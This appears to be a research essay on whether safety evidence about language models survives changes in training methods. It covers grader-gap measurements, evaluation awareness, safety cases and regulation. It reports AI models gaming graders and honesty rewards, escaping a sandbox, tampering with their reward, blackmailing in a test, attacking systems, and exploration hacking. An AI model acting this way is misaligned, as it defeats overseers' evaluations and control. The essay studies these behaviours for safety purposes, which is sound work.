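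The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents lowered its rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty and promises made the model more honest in general. Both copies were trained on such text, so the gap between them should still be reliable, but the individual percentages are less trustworthy. The gap was also larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one in a second honesty test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

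A developer who tested only the early checkpoint would have found a modest gap, and that evidence would have been out of date by the end of the same run. Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the change. On the researchers' reward-seeking tests, two checkpoints from the o3 lineage reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. The comparison is loose because these tests used a different mix of tasks from the promise experiment. A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

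Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads internal activations detected grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 internally represented how easy its environment was to exploit, and did so more as training went on. Suppressing its representation of the grader lowered its training reward and changed its behaviour, mostly in style and presentation. These signs are weaker evidence than a grader gap, because a model can represent that it will be graded without acting on that information.

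The grader gap in o3 doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or pleases the grader to protect some other goal. Carlsmith's schemer would also follow the grader for as long as the grader had power over it, so a large gap doesn't rule out scheming. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a stated kind of input, so a model with a small gap on coding tasks could still have a large one elsewhere. They chose coding partly because they expected the effect to be strongest where developers do the most reinforcement learning.

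### Checks on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which authority o3 tries to please, so its results can't establish that the method works. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, every version sided with the authority it was trained to please. The results were less clear on other coding evaluations. In several, the version trained to please users showed almost no preference for users over the grader, probably because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

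They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had independently trained to hack their rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the same work, reports that the average gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacks. The gap changed far less for the second model, which is based on Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi model had learned hacking less deeply.

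The match is encouraging because a method that always pointed to the grader would not have separated the two hackers. It also shows that training a model to hack makes it seek reward only under some conditions. A model can hack through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the reward. The size of the effect in gpt-oss-120b is a poor predictor of its size in a model that learned to hack differently.

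### The attempt with Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is one of the few models on which outsiders can repeat a study of training stages, because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project for the AI safety research course ARENA 9.0, applied the contrastive method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate. vigji published the code, training documents, fine-tuned adapters and all evaluation outputs, so others can check the result.

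Two differences between the studies could each explain the disagreement. The o3 checkpoints were taken during a long run at a leading laboratory, which has far more computing power for reinforcement learning than Ai2. If reward-seeking appears only after extensive reinforcement learning, Olmo's RLVR stage may have ended too soon. The stages before RLVR also differ. Olmo had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and what reinforcement learning amplifies depends on what the model already does, as Zhao and colleagues found with solution formats.

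Another possibility is that Olmo didn't use its new beliefs. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about what the grader rewarded but often failed to apply this while coding. They changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent, but recall stayed low in some environments. The method also needs a model with a clear idea of what a grader is, which they expect to be sharper in more capable models. If Olmo lacked that idea or didn't apply its beliefs, the gap would be near zero whatever its motives. Researchers could rule this out by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader and confirming that the method detects it, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

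OpenAI and Ai2 each contributed one lineage, which is too few to separate the effect of the pipeline from ordinary variation between training runs.

vigji called the outcome good news for Olmo's alignment. That seems fair for this one tendency, as long as the method worked on Olmo. The result counts against any general claim that RLVR produces reward-seekers. It gives little reason to doubt the trend in o3, and a developer with a third pipeline could not safely assume either outcome.

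### Evaluation awareness rises, falls and rises again

RLVR did change a related tendency in the same family of models, verbalized evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it may be in a test and mentions this in its output. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found that newer open-weight models do this more often, and that it makes them look safer in tests than they otherwise would. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) used Olmo's public checkpoints to find where in training the tendency arises.

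Bharadwaj and Kirk measured verbalized evaluation awareness on five safety benchmarks. It was negligible during pretraining, at about 1%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, preference training brought it back down, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised it again. Bharadwaj and Kirk also compared two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which share a pretrained model and the data for every later stage. Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR, and its rate of verbalized evaluation awareness was roughly twice as high.

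The preference training here was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. For a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where π₀ is the model before this stage, β sets how strongly the loss holds the model to that starting point, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by making the better response more likely relative to the worse one. The loss treats each response as a whole, so it can also change habits that nobody was judging. If the worse responses happened to mention testing more often, DPO would discourage such remarks. This could explain the fall in Olmo 3, but the drop alone doesn't establish it.

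One reader doubted the large jump between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, because a note in the project's files warned that different AI judges had scored different stages. The researchers replied that the note was out of date and that they had used the same judge, gpt-5-mini, throughout. The jump is still hard to interpret because a pretrained model rarely comments on its own situation, so a rate of 1% may reflect how it writes more than what it recognizes.

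An older safety score is comparable with one from a later training stage only if the developer measured evaluation awareness at both stages. If a model refuses more harmful requests after RLVR but also remarks more often that it is probably being tested, some or all of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

The Olmo results are a reason to treat evaluation awareness and reward-seeking as separate tendencies, since a model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behavior. RLVR made these models mention tests more often, but vigji found no sign that it made Olmo follow its grader.

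Open training data allow finer tracing. Ai2 describes how Goodfire used Olmo's post-training data to predict changes in behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and try targeted fixes without giving up the broader gains in ability. Outsiders can't do this for o3 or Gemini, whose training data are not public.

### Traits that come from the teacher

Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to SFT. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined three traits that a Gemini model has after SFT alone and other models lack: expressing negative emotion, being confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a test scenario they call highly contrived.

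Engels and Nanda found that removing the training examples that show an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove the trait. To find out why, they compared the post-training of Gemini and Olmo. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not.

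The researchers don't know exactly what in the remaining data transmits the traits. Very mild versions of a trait might get past the filter. Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it. This happens when both models started from the same weights. The choice of teacher made less difference to negative emotion, perhaps because the prompts in this experiment did too little to determine that behaviour.

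So a developer could keep the optimizer, architecture and prompts the same but get a model with different safety properties by having a newer model write the answers. Any claim about SFT should therefore specify the teacher model. Filtering a dataset for a trait is also weak evidence that the trained model lacks it, since in these experiments the trait remained after the filters removed the visible examples.

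The Gemini findings point to SFT and the o3 findings to reinforcement learning, but both can be right because they concern different traits in different models. The two routes can also combine. Engels and Nanda note that once a teacher has a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. If a reward-seeking model wrote the SFT answers for its successor, the successor might inherit some of that tendency before its own reinforcement learning began. Nobody has reported testing this with the grader gap.

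### When a narrow habit spreads

Some training also changes behaviour it doesn't reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations. If this always happened, a developer who found reward hacking late in training would have to treat all earlier alignment tests as out of date.

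The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team tried to reproduce the finding with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The team followed both of Anthropic's set-ups. In one, the prompt tells the model about possible hacks, and in the other the model learns about them from synthetic documents. Both set-ups then train the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

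The replication in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* was partial. The prompted set-up produced more extreme examples of misalignment, but some of the runs that used documents had a higher overall rate. One of the most misaligned models was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo trained with documents. So the general effect can appear outside Anthropic's pipeline, but its rate and severity depend on how the model learned about the hacks.

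Misalignment was also more common in runs trained without a penalty, where the model reasoned about the hack in its written output. The team thinks a similar effect in commercial training could contribute to written reasoning that doesn't reflect what a model is doing. Adding such a penalty might change both how often misalignment occurs and how easy it is to see.

The wording of training prompts can affect how a model generalizes. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, which narrows the difference between what they reward and what they appear to want. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this partly prevents misalignment from spreading, though it can still lead to undesirable generalization.

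Good behaviour can spread similarly. In 2026, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk or willingness to accept correction, in areas such as health, science and education. They then tested the models on more than 50 independent benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The models scored better on over 80% of them than a baseline that had used the same amount of computation.

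Together with the hacking results, this makes it hard to argue that reinforcement learning in itself pushes models towards or away from alignment. Much of the effect depends on what the reward encourages. I would be careful about calling good benchmark scores "alignment", however, because a reward-seeking model that recognizes a benchmark would also tend to score well on it. Measuring the grader gap before and after beneficial-trait training would help show whether the models had acquired the traits or had learned that graders reward them.

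### Looking for a law that holds across pipelines

If every pipeline needs its own measurements, it would help to know which quantities to measure, and one way to find out is to study many pipelines at once. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used over 100 training pipelines to train agents on one or more tasks in sequence, then observed them in more than 250 environments outside their training. Salient features were an important influence on how goals generalised. A study this broad is feasible with agents that take little compute to train, but far from feasible with frontier language models.

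Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make any given trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurable, comparable quantities. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

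A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which is a good introduction to this way of thinking. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta T=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

Here s is 1 for a response that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, T is the share of responses with the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies a response's weight. The covariance is positive if w is higher on average for responses with the trait than for the rest.

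Suppose half of a model's responses show a trait, and an update multiplies the weight of those responses by w = 1.2 and the weight of the others by w = 0.8. The covariance between w and the trait is 0.1 and the average of w is 1, so the trait's share rises from 50% to 60%. With the same factors, a share of 1% would have risen to about 1.5%, and a share of zero would have stayed at zero.

A trait can spread without earning reward itself. One experiment with small language models based reward on a hidden measure of quality, and varied how common a trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, and the Price equation closely matched both changes. If no response showed a trait, its frequency could not change, however strong the correlation.

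*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, gives a more precise account of why the starting model matters. It focuses on a model's alignment-relevant properties just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. One of its themes is that patterns that are already common gain the most.

The Price equation gives the change in a trait once the growth factors are known. Those factors depend on the rewards, the data and the current model, so even if the equation is correct in every pipeline, it doesn't make results from one pipeline valid in another. After a change of method, a reviewer could reuse the equation but would have to measure its inputs again.

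Trait Selection Decomposition leads to one prediction that a developer could use. With computation held fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* earlier reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

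The softmax update from the previous section shows how such a line can arise. Under that update, the score of a rare strategy rises in proportion to how often the model tries it. Suppose the model thinks about reward in a fraction p of its responses in every environment, and uses a habit that works only in the current environment in a fraction q. Both earn the same reward. With N environments, the general strategy gets updates from all of them and each local habit from only one, so the general strategy takes off first if roughly

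$$Np>q$$

If q is 1 in 100, this takes more than 100 environments when p is 1 in 10,000, and more than 10,000 when p is 1 in a million. The condition stays the same if the total number of updates is fixed, because adding environments leaves fewer updates for each local habit, while the general strategy still benefits from every update.

The calculation assumes that learning to think about reward in one environment makes the model do so equally in all the others. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, the result depends on this transfer. If only a tenth of each update carried over, the general strategy would need about ten times as many environments. The same comment also points to how quickly a strategy improves with practice. Thinking explicitly about reward might score poorly at first and still become the dominant strategy if it helps the model find better ways to score.

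This could also help explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. The toy model would predict more reward-seeking in o3 if OpenAI's run covered a wider range of environments than Ai2's. However, no published experiment has varied only the range of environments in either pipeline.

Varied training is the standard remedy for shortcuts, but it may not remove reward-seeking. When Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position during training, their agent stopped simply running right, because that no longer earned the reward. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader wants still earns full reward in every new environment, so added variety gives training nothing to correct and may strengthen the tendency. Evidence that varied training removed a shortcut in one model is therefore not evidence that it would prevent reward-seeking in another.

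## What safety-case practice and regulation ask for when a method changes

Few rules call for reassessing a model just because its optimizer or architecture has changed. Most apply when a model's capabilities, tendencies or risks change, so a developer who changes the training method must first find out whether any of these are different. Published safety-case sketches are more specific, because they state assumptions about training that a reviewer can compare with the new method.

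### Where training evidence enters a safety case

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, write the risk from scheming as a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{will scheme}\mid\text{can scheme})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{will scheme})$$

Evidence about inductive bias bears on the middle term. For example, if researchers identified properties of training that have led to scheming before, a developer could argue that its own training lacks them. This argument is weaker after a change of method, because the list of properties comes from older methods and a new one could cause scheming in another way.

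Suppose a model can scheme, the developer estimates a 1% chance that it will, and the control measures would fail to stop a scheming model 5% of the time. The total risk is 0.05%. If a new optimizer invalidates the evidence for the 1%, the developer has no basis for any figure below 100%, and the total risk could be as high as 5%. The change is less likely to invalidate the 5% figure, because red teams test control measures assuming the model is hostile. That figure still depends on the model's abilities and, if monitors read the model's reasoning, on that reasoning staying readable.

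In 2024, Balesni and colleagues considered the science of alignment too immature for an alignment argument to be a core part of a safety case. They wanted developers to rely mainly on showing that a model can't scheme, can't cause serious harm, or can't get past control measures. Some of the same researchers have since worked on the missing evidence for alignment, including Scheurer, who helped develop the grader-gap method. This work gives an alignment argument better measurements to draw on, but it is not a revised safety case.

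Anthropic already uses alignment arguments alongside others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not detected is very unlikely in the models it covers. Four claims support this conclusion, and a change of training method would affect them differently:

| Basis of the claim | How likely undetected misalignment is, on this basis | After a change of method |
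|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Weaker, because the new model has less in common with them |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely | Weaker, if those processes used the old method |
| The specific training processes for these models | Somewhat unlikely | Needs a new argument |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely | Needs repeating on the new model |

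The report's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. It has no separate entry for a change of training method.

### Assumptions in the debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of training as its central evidence. Two AI systems debate a question, a human judges the debate, and the verdict determines both systems' rewards. This game is meant to make honesty the best strategy for both sides. If it does, the system would give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases at the game's equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

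The argument has several assumptions that a change of method could break:

| Assumption | Changes that would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Training gets close to the equilibrium | A new optimizer, a different step-size schedule or a shorter run |
| The systems don't avoid strategies that would earn more reward | A new pretrained model or reinforcement-learning algorithm |
| Honest answers win debates | A new debate format, or judges who make different mistakes |
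| Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low | Less frequent retraining, or none |
| The setting can tolerate a few errors | A large gain in capability, or wider access to the outside world |

The claim that honesty wins is about the game, so it should still hold if the optimizer changes, but whether training reaches the equilibrium depends on the training method.

The second assumption is the hardest to re-establish. A model could engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding a good strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees" against this but don't know how to obtain robust ones. Their early ideas include interpretability methods and experiments on models trained to exploration hack. Both kinds of evidence come from particular networks, so a new architecture or training algorithm would put the guarantee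 in doubt as well.

Retraining during deployment limits the damage from errors that appear later. Under ideal conditions, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

where ρ bounds the harm from one decision, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. Moving from daily to weekly retraining multiplies the bound by seven. That may look like a minor operational change, but it affects this safety case more directly than many changes to the optimizer would.

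Two training methods with the same error rate can go wrong on different inputs. The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues largely avoids this problem by restricting the system to a setting where no small set of errors can do much damage. A case for a high-stakes setting would also have to address which inputs the errors fall on.

In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases as a way to keep safety cases current. They attach measurable indicators to the claims in a case, and a value outside its limits triggers a review of the affected claim. Most of the obvious indicators, such as incident counts and test scores, change only after the model's behaviour has changed. For a claim about inductive bias, the training configuration could be an indicator, so that a change from AdamW to Muon would trigger a review before the new model exists.

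### When the EU code requires a new assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a way to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

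A provider that signs the safety chapter must write a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report has to justify why the risks are acceptable, and it must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples of such grounds include:

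- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, what its tools and setting let it do) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training.
- New developments have undermined the validity of earlier evaluations outside the test environment.

The examples don't include a new optimizer. But if a provider's justification relies on a bias found under AdamW, a change of optimizer is a foreseeable condition under which the justification might fail. Once the provider lists that condition, changing the optimizer is grounds for an update even if no test has found a difference. A reviewer should therefore check whether the listed conditions include a change in training method, because otherwise the provider can wait for signs that the model has changed before updating.

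The code comes closer to naming an added stage of reinforcement learning as a trigger for a new assessment, since it lists further post-training as an example of how a model might change. The change still has to be material, but a change in propensities alone can qualify, so a rise in reward-seeking would count even if benchmark scores stayed flat. When a provider deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

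Changing the optimizer for pretraining normally produces a new model, which needs a full assessment before release anyway. The provider may still reuse parts of earlier assessments that remain appropriate, but the code does not specify how to decide which parts those are, which is the difficult question for evidence about inductive bias.

The code also requires a provider to reassess its whole risk-management framework if the way it develops models will change materially and it can reasonably foresee that this could make the risks of at least one model unacceptable. This is the code's most direct reference to method, but the requirement doesn't apply if the provider can't reasonably foresee that outcome.

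### Equal scores and the "similarly safe" exemption

A provider can skip some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, and the provider must know enough about it. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces three criteria for the comparison. First, the provider must not foresee the new model causing the risk in a materially different way. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on general and risk-specific capability benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Third, no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations can be one that the provider could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk.

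Suppose a provider retrains an assessed model with Muon instead of AdamW, and its benchmark scores stay the same. The benchmarks in the test measure capability, so a change in the model's propensities would count only if the provider knew of it or had other reason to suspect it. A provider that never compared the two models' propensities might not know of any change. Cortesi and colleagues found that networks with nearly equal error can make different predictions, so equal scores are weak evidence that nothing else changed.

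The code partly guards against this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty from missing information. A strict regulator could count an untested change of optimizer as missing information. A provider whose model qualifies for the exemption on a given risk doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from updating its report at least every six months. The exemption is least relevant to a developer's next flagship model, which will usually score higher than the last one.

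### What triggers a review under company frameworks

Gains in capability and risk are the main triggers in Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research. A new optimizer could trigger this second requirement, but only after Anthropic had judged that the risk was higher.

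The policy's requirements for Risk Reports can also apply when a method changes. These reports describe Anthropic's mitigations, including those for alignment, and the company must either keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy changes. If a report presents a particular training procedure as a reason for confidence, Anthropic would have to report replacing it. It would generally do so in the next Risk Report, which could be months after the change.

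OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also tied their commitments to capability thresholds, as Buhl and colleagues note. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards didn't address. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a safety-case review before external launch when a model reached a critical capability level.

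An earlier Google DeepMind framework, from May 2024, came closer to a trigger based on training. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute counts algorithmic improvements as extra compute, so an optimizer that halved the compute needed to reach a given ability would count as a twofold increase, regardless of its effect on the model's goals.

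| Framework | Gain in capability | New optimizer or architecture | New training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, if material | If it materially changes the model, or if the provider listed it as a condition | The same, with further post-training as a named example |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, if significant | If it significantly raises certain risks | The same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if the model might reach a new threshold | Only through capability | Only through capability |
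| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, at critical levels | Only through capability | Only through capability |

Making every change of method a trigger for full reassessment would close these gaps, but developers adjust their training constantly and would have an incentive to call each change minor. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar problem with capability thresholds, where a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so leads to very burdensome measures. It would probably work better to run a short set of tests after a wide range of changes, and a full assessment only if those tests find a difference. The EU code already allows lighter evaluations at set points in development, and a provider could make a change of optimizer one of those points.

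### How other fields handle a changed design

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects might be. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new submission, as long as it tests them as agreed. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

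An AI developer could similarly specify, before switching to Muon, which propensities it will measure and what result would make it keep AdamW. This is harder than for most medical devices because there is no record of a model's true motives comparable to the confirmed diagnoses used to check a scan-reading program. The main benefit would be committing the developer to a standard before it sees results it has a commercial reason to accept.

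Functional safety, the engineering field behind standards for industrial and automotive control systems, has a stricter approach to past experience. Engineers can sometimes justify a component by showing that it is "proven in use", meaning that it has worked for long enough under similar conditions. If it has had no failures in n independent uses, the highest failure rate p consistent with this at 95% confidence comes from

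$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With three million uses and no failure, p is about one in a million. The count applies to the component's design at the time, so engineers can't simply keep counting from three million after a redesign. They have to gather new evidence or show that the change doesn't affect the relevant function.

By this standard, years of good behaviour from AdamW-trained models would be weak evidence about Muon-trained models unless the developer could explain why the switch doesn't matter. The formula also assumes that future uses resemble past ones, and a schemer waiting for a rare opportunity would violate that assumption even if the method stayed the same.

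### Anthropic's 2026 rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the training environments, and resumed training.

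In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

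These were changes to tasks and rewards, so the case isn't direct evidence about optimizers or architectures. It does show that three days of training can make evidence out of date. A test of Mythos Preview from before the three days that were discarded could have missed the notes to the reviewer. The rollback kept earlier evidence relevant by restoring the model it described. A developer that finds a problem after changing its pretraining optimizer may have to repeat much of the run to do the same.

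Reviewers should ask for a claim's conditions to come from logs of the actual training run, not from the intended recipe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that the reward function had accidentally been exposed to about 8% of chains of thought, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had worked to avoid training on reasoning, so a claim based on its intended recipe would have been wrong.

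Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that the choice of environments can change a model's dispositions without any change of optimizer or architecture.

It is less clear how much the spring overhaul helped. Anthropic later investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. In a simulated version of one task, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause in training for the biased reasoning behind the worst incident. It suspects that later models improved because of better environments. It also found that adding alignment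 environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the newer models may differ in other ways, so comparing releases can't isolate the environments' effect.

Anthropic had not learned from the pre-release audits that misalignment this severe was present. After a change of method, a developer would naturally use a fresh alignment assessment to replace older evidence. If such an assessment can miss behaviour this serious, passing it again after the change gives only moderate reassurance.

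### What an outside reviewer can find out

Outsiders know that Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon because their developers published the details. Anthropic was unusually frank about environments and rewards in its account of its rollback, but didn't mention the optimizer or architecture. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi observed that the August report contained a lot of new information that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". Anthropic's policy allows it to redact technical details of its models and training methods from the public version.

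The Anthropic policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has redactions that would keep outside researchers from judging its conclusions. Reviewers then see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They can publish their disagreements but not confidential details such as the architecture, so the public might learn that a reviewer was worried about a change but not what the change was.

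It is uncertain whether that requirement applies now. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met it. Access can also come through a separate agreement. For the four incidents, Anthropic gave the independent evaluator METR access to a wide range of transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information.

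The EU's AI Office receives more information than the public does. A Model Report must describe the architecture, training method and data at a high level, and explain how they differ from those of the provider's other models on the market. It must also outline the techniques the provider plans to use over the next six months. The Office can request a detailed description of the architecture, but the corresponding list of documents doesn't include one for the training method. A provider could probably meet the high-level requirement without disclosing Muon's step size or the constants in its code, which can affect the solution that training approaches.

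Providers also fill in a documentation form that covers architecture and training methodology. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code only recommends publishing such documentation. If a provider does not publish the form, the public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, from which the provider may remove sensitive commercial information. An updated report comes with a changelog of changes to the report, so a modified training recipe appears there only if it led to an update.

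A reviewer without access to the training recipe can't reliably infer it from the model. Outlier activations might indicate a different optimizer, but normalization and embeddings affect them too. The reviewer can ask the developer for a signed list of every training change it has made since collecting the evidence, and for the exact settings under confidentiality. If the developer won't provide the list, the reviewer has no grounds for assuming that a bias measured on an earlier model is still present.

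## Designing the tests that renew the evidence

There is no established procedure for renewing evidence about inductive bias after the training method changes. The procedure below combines the research and safety-case practice described so far, and a developer would need to adapt it.

Suppose a developer has a safety case for a model trained with AdamW. Its next model will use Muon, normalize queries and keys, and go through a longer run of RLVR. The developer could proceed in six steps:

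1. List what changed, using the logs of both training runs and not the intended recipes.
2. Match each change to the claims whose conditions it breaks.
3. Sort those claims. Keep a claim on argument plus a cheap check, measure it again on small models, or withdraw it until tests on the actual model support it.
4. Set the pass mark in advance: the measure, the largest acceptable change, the number of runs and the checkpoint to test.
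5. Run the tests and report every run, including the failures.
6. Record what would void the result, such as a larger batch or more reinforcement learning than the tests covered.

The list of changes is usually longer than the developer expects. In the shorter pretraining runs of *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), AdamW had a weight decay of 0.2 and 2,000 warm-up steps, while Muon had a weight decay of 0.1 and no warm-up. A log entry that reads "AdamW to Muon" would omit both differences. Settings also change within a single pipeline. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers reset the optimizer's state at the start of each midtraining stage and switched off several terms that had balanced the load among the model's experts during pretraining.

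### Sorting the claims

A claim can stay if the argument for it doesn't involve the part that changed and a check that takes little compute supports it. Measuring the effect again on small models is reasonable when they already show it and its direction stays the same as model size increases. The developer should withdraw a claim if the effect appears only in large models or after long training, or if nobody knows whether small models can show it.

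| Claim in the old safety case | Relevant change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights give mostly simple functions | Query and key normalization | Keep; score untrained networks of the new design |
| The model learns short word sequences before long ones | Muon | Keep; compare saved checkpoints with n-gram counts |
| The model relies on intended features more than on shortcuts | Muon | Measure again on small models |
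| Reinforcement learning leaves unrelated abilities mostly intact | Longer RLVR | Measure again on small models |
| The model doesn't choose its behaviour to please its grader | Longer RLVR | Withdraw until shown on the actual model |
| The model's written reasoning stays readable | Longer RLVR | Withdraw until shown on the actual model |

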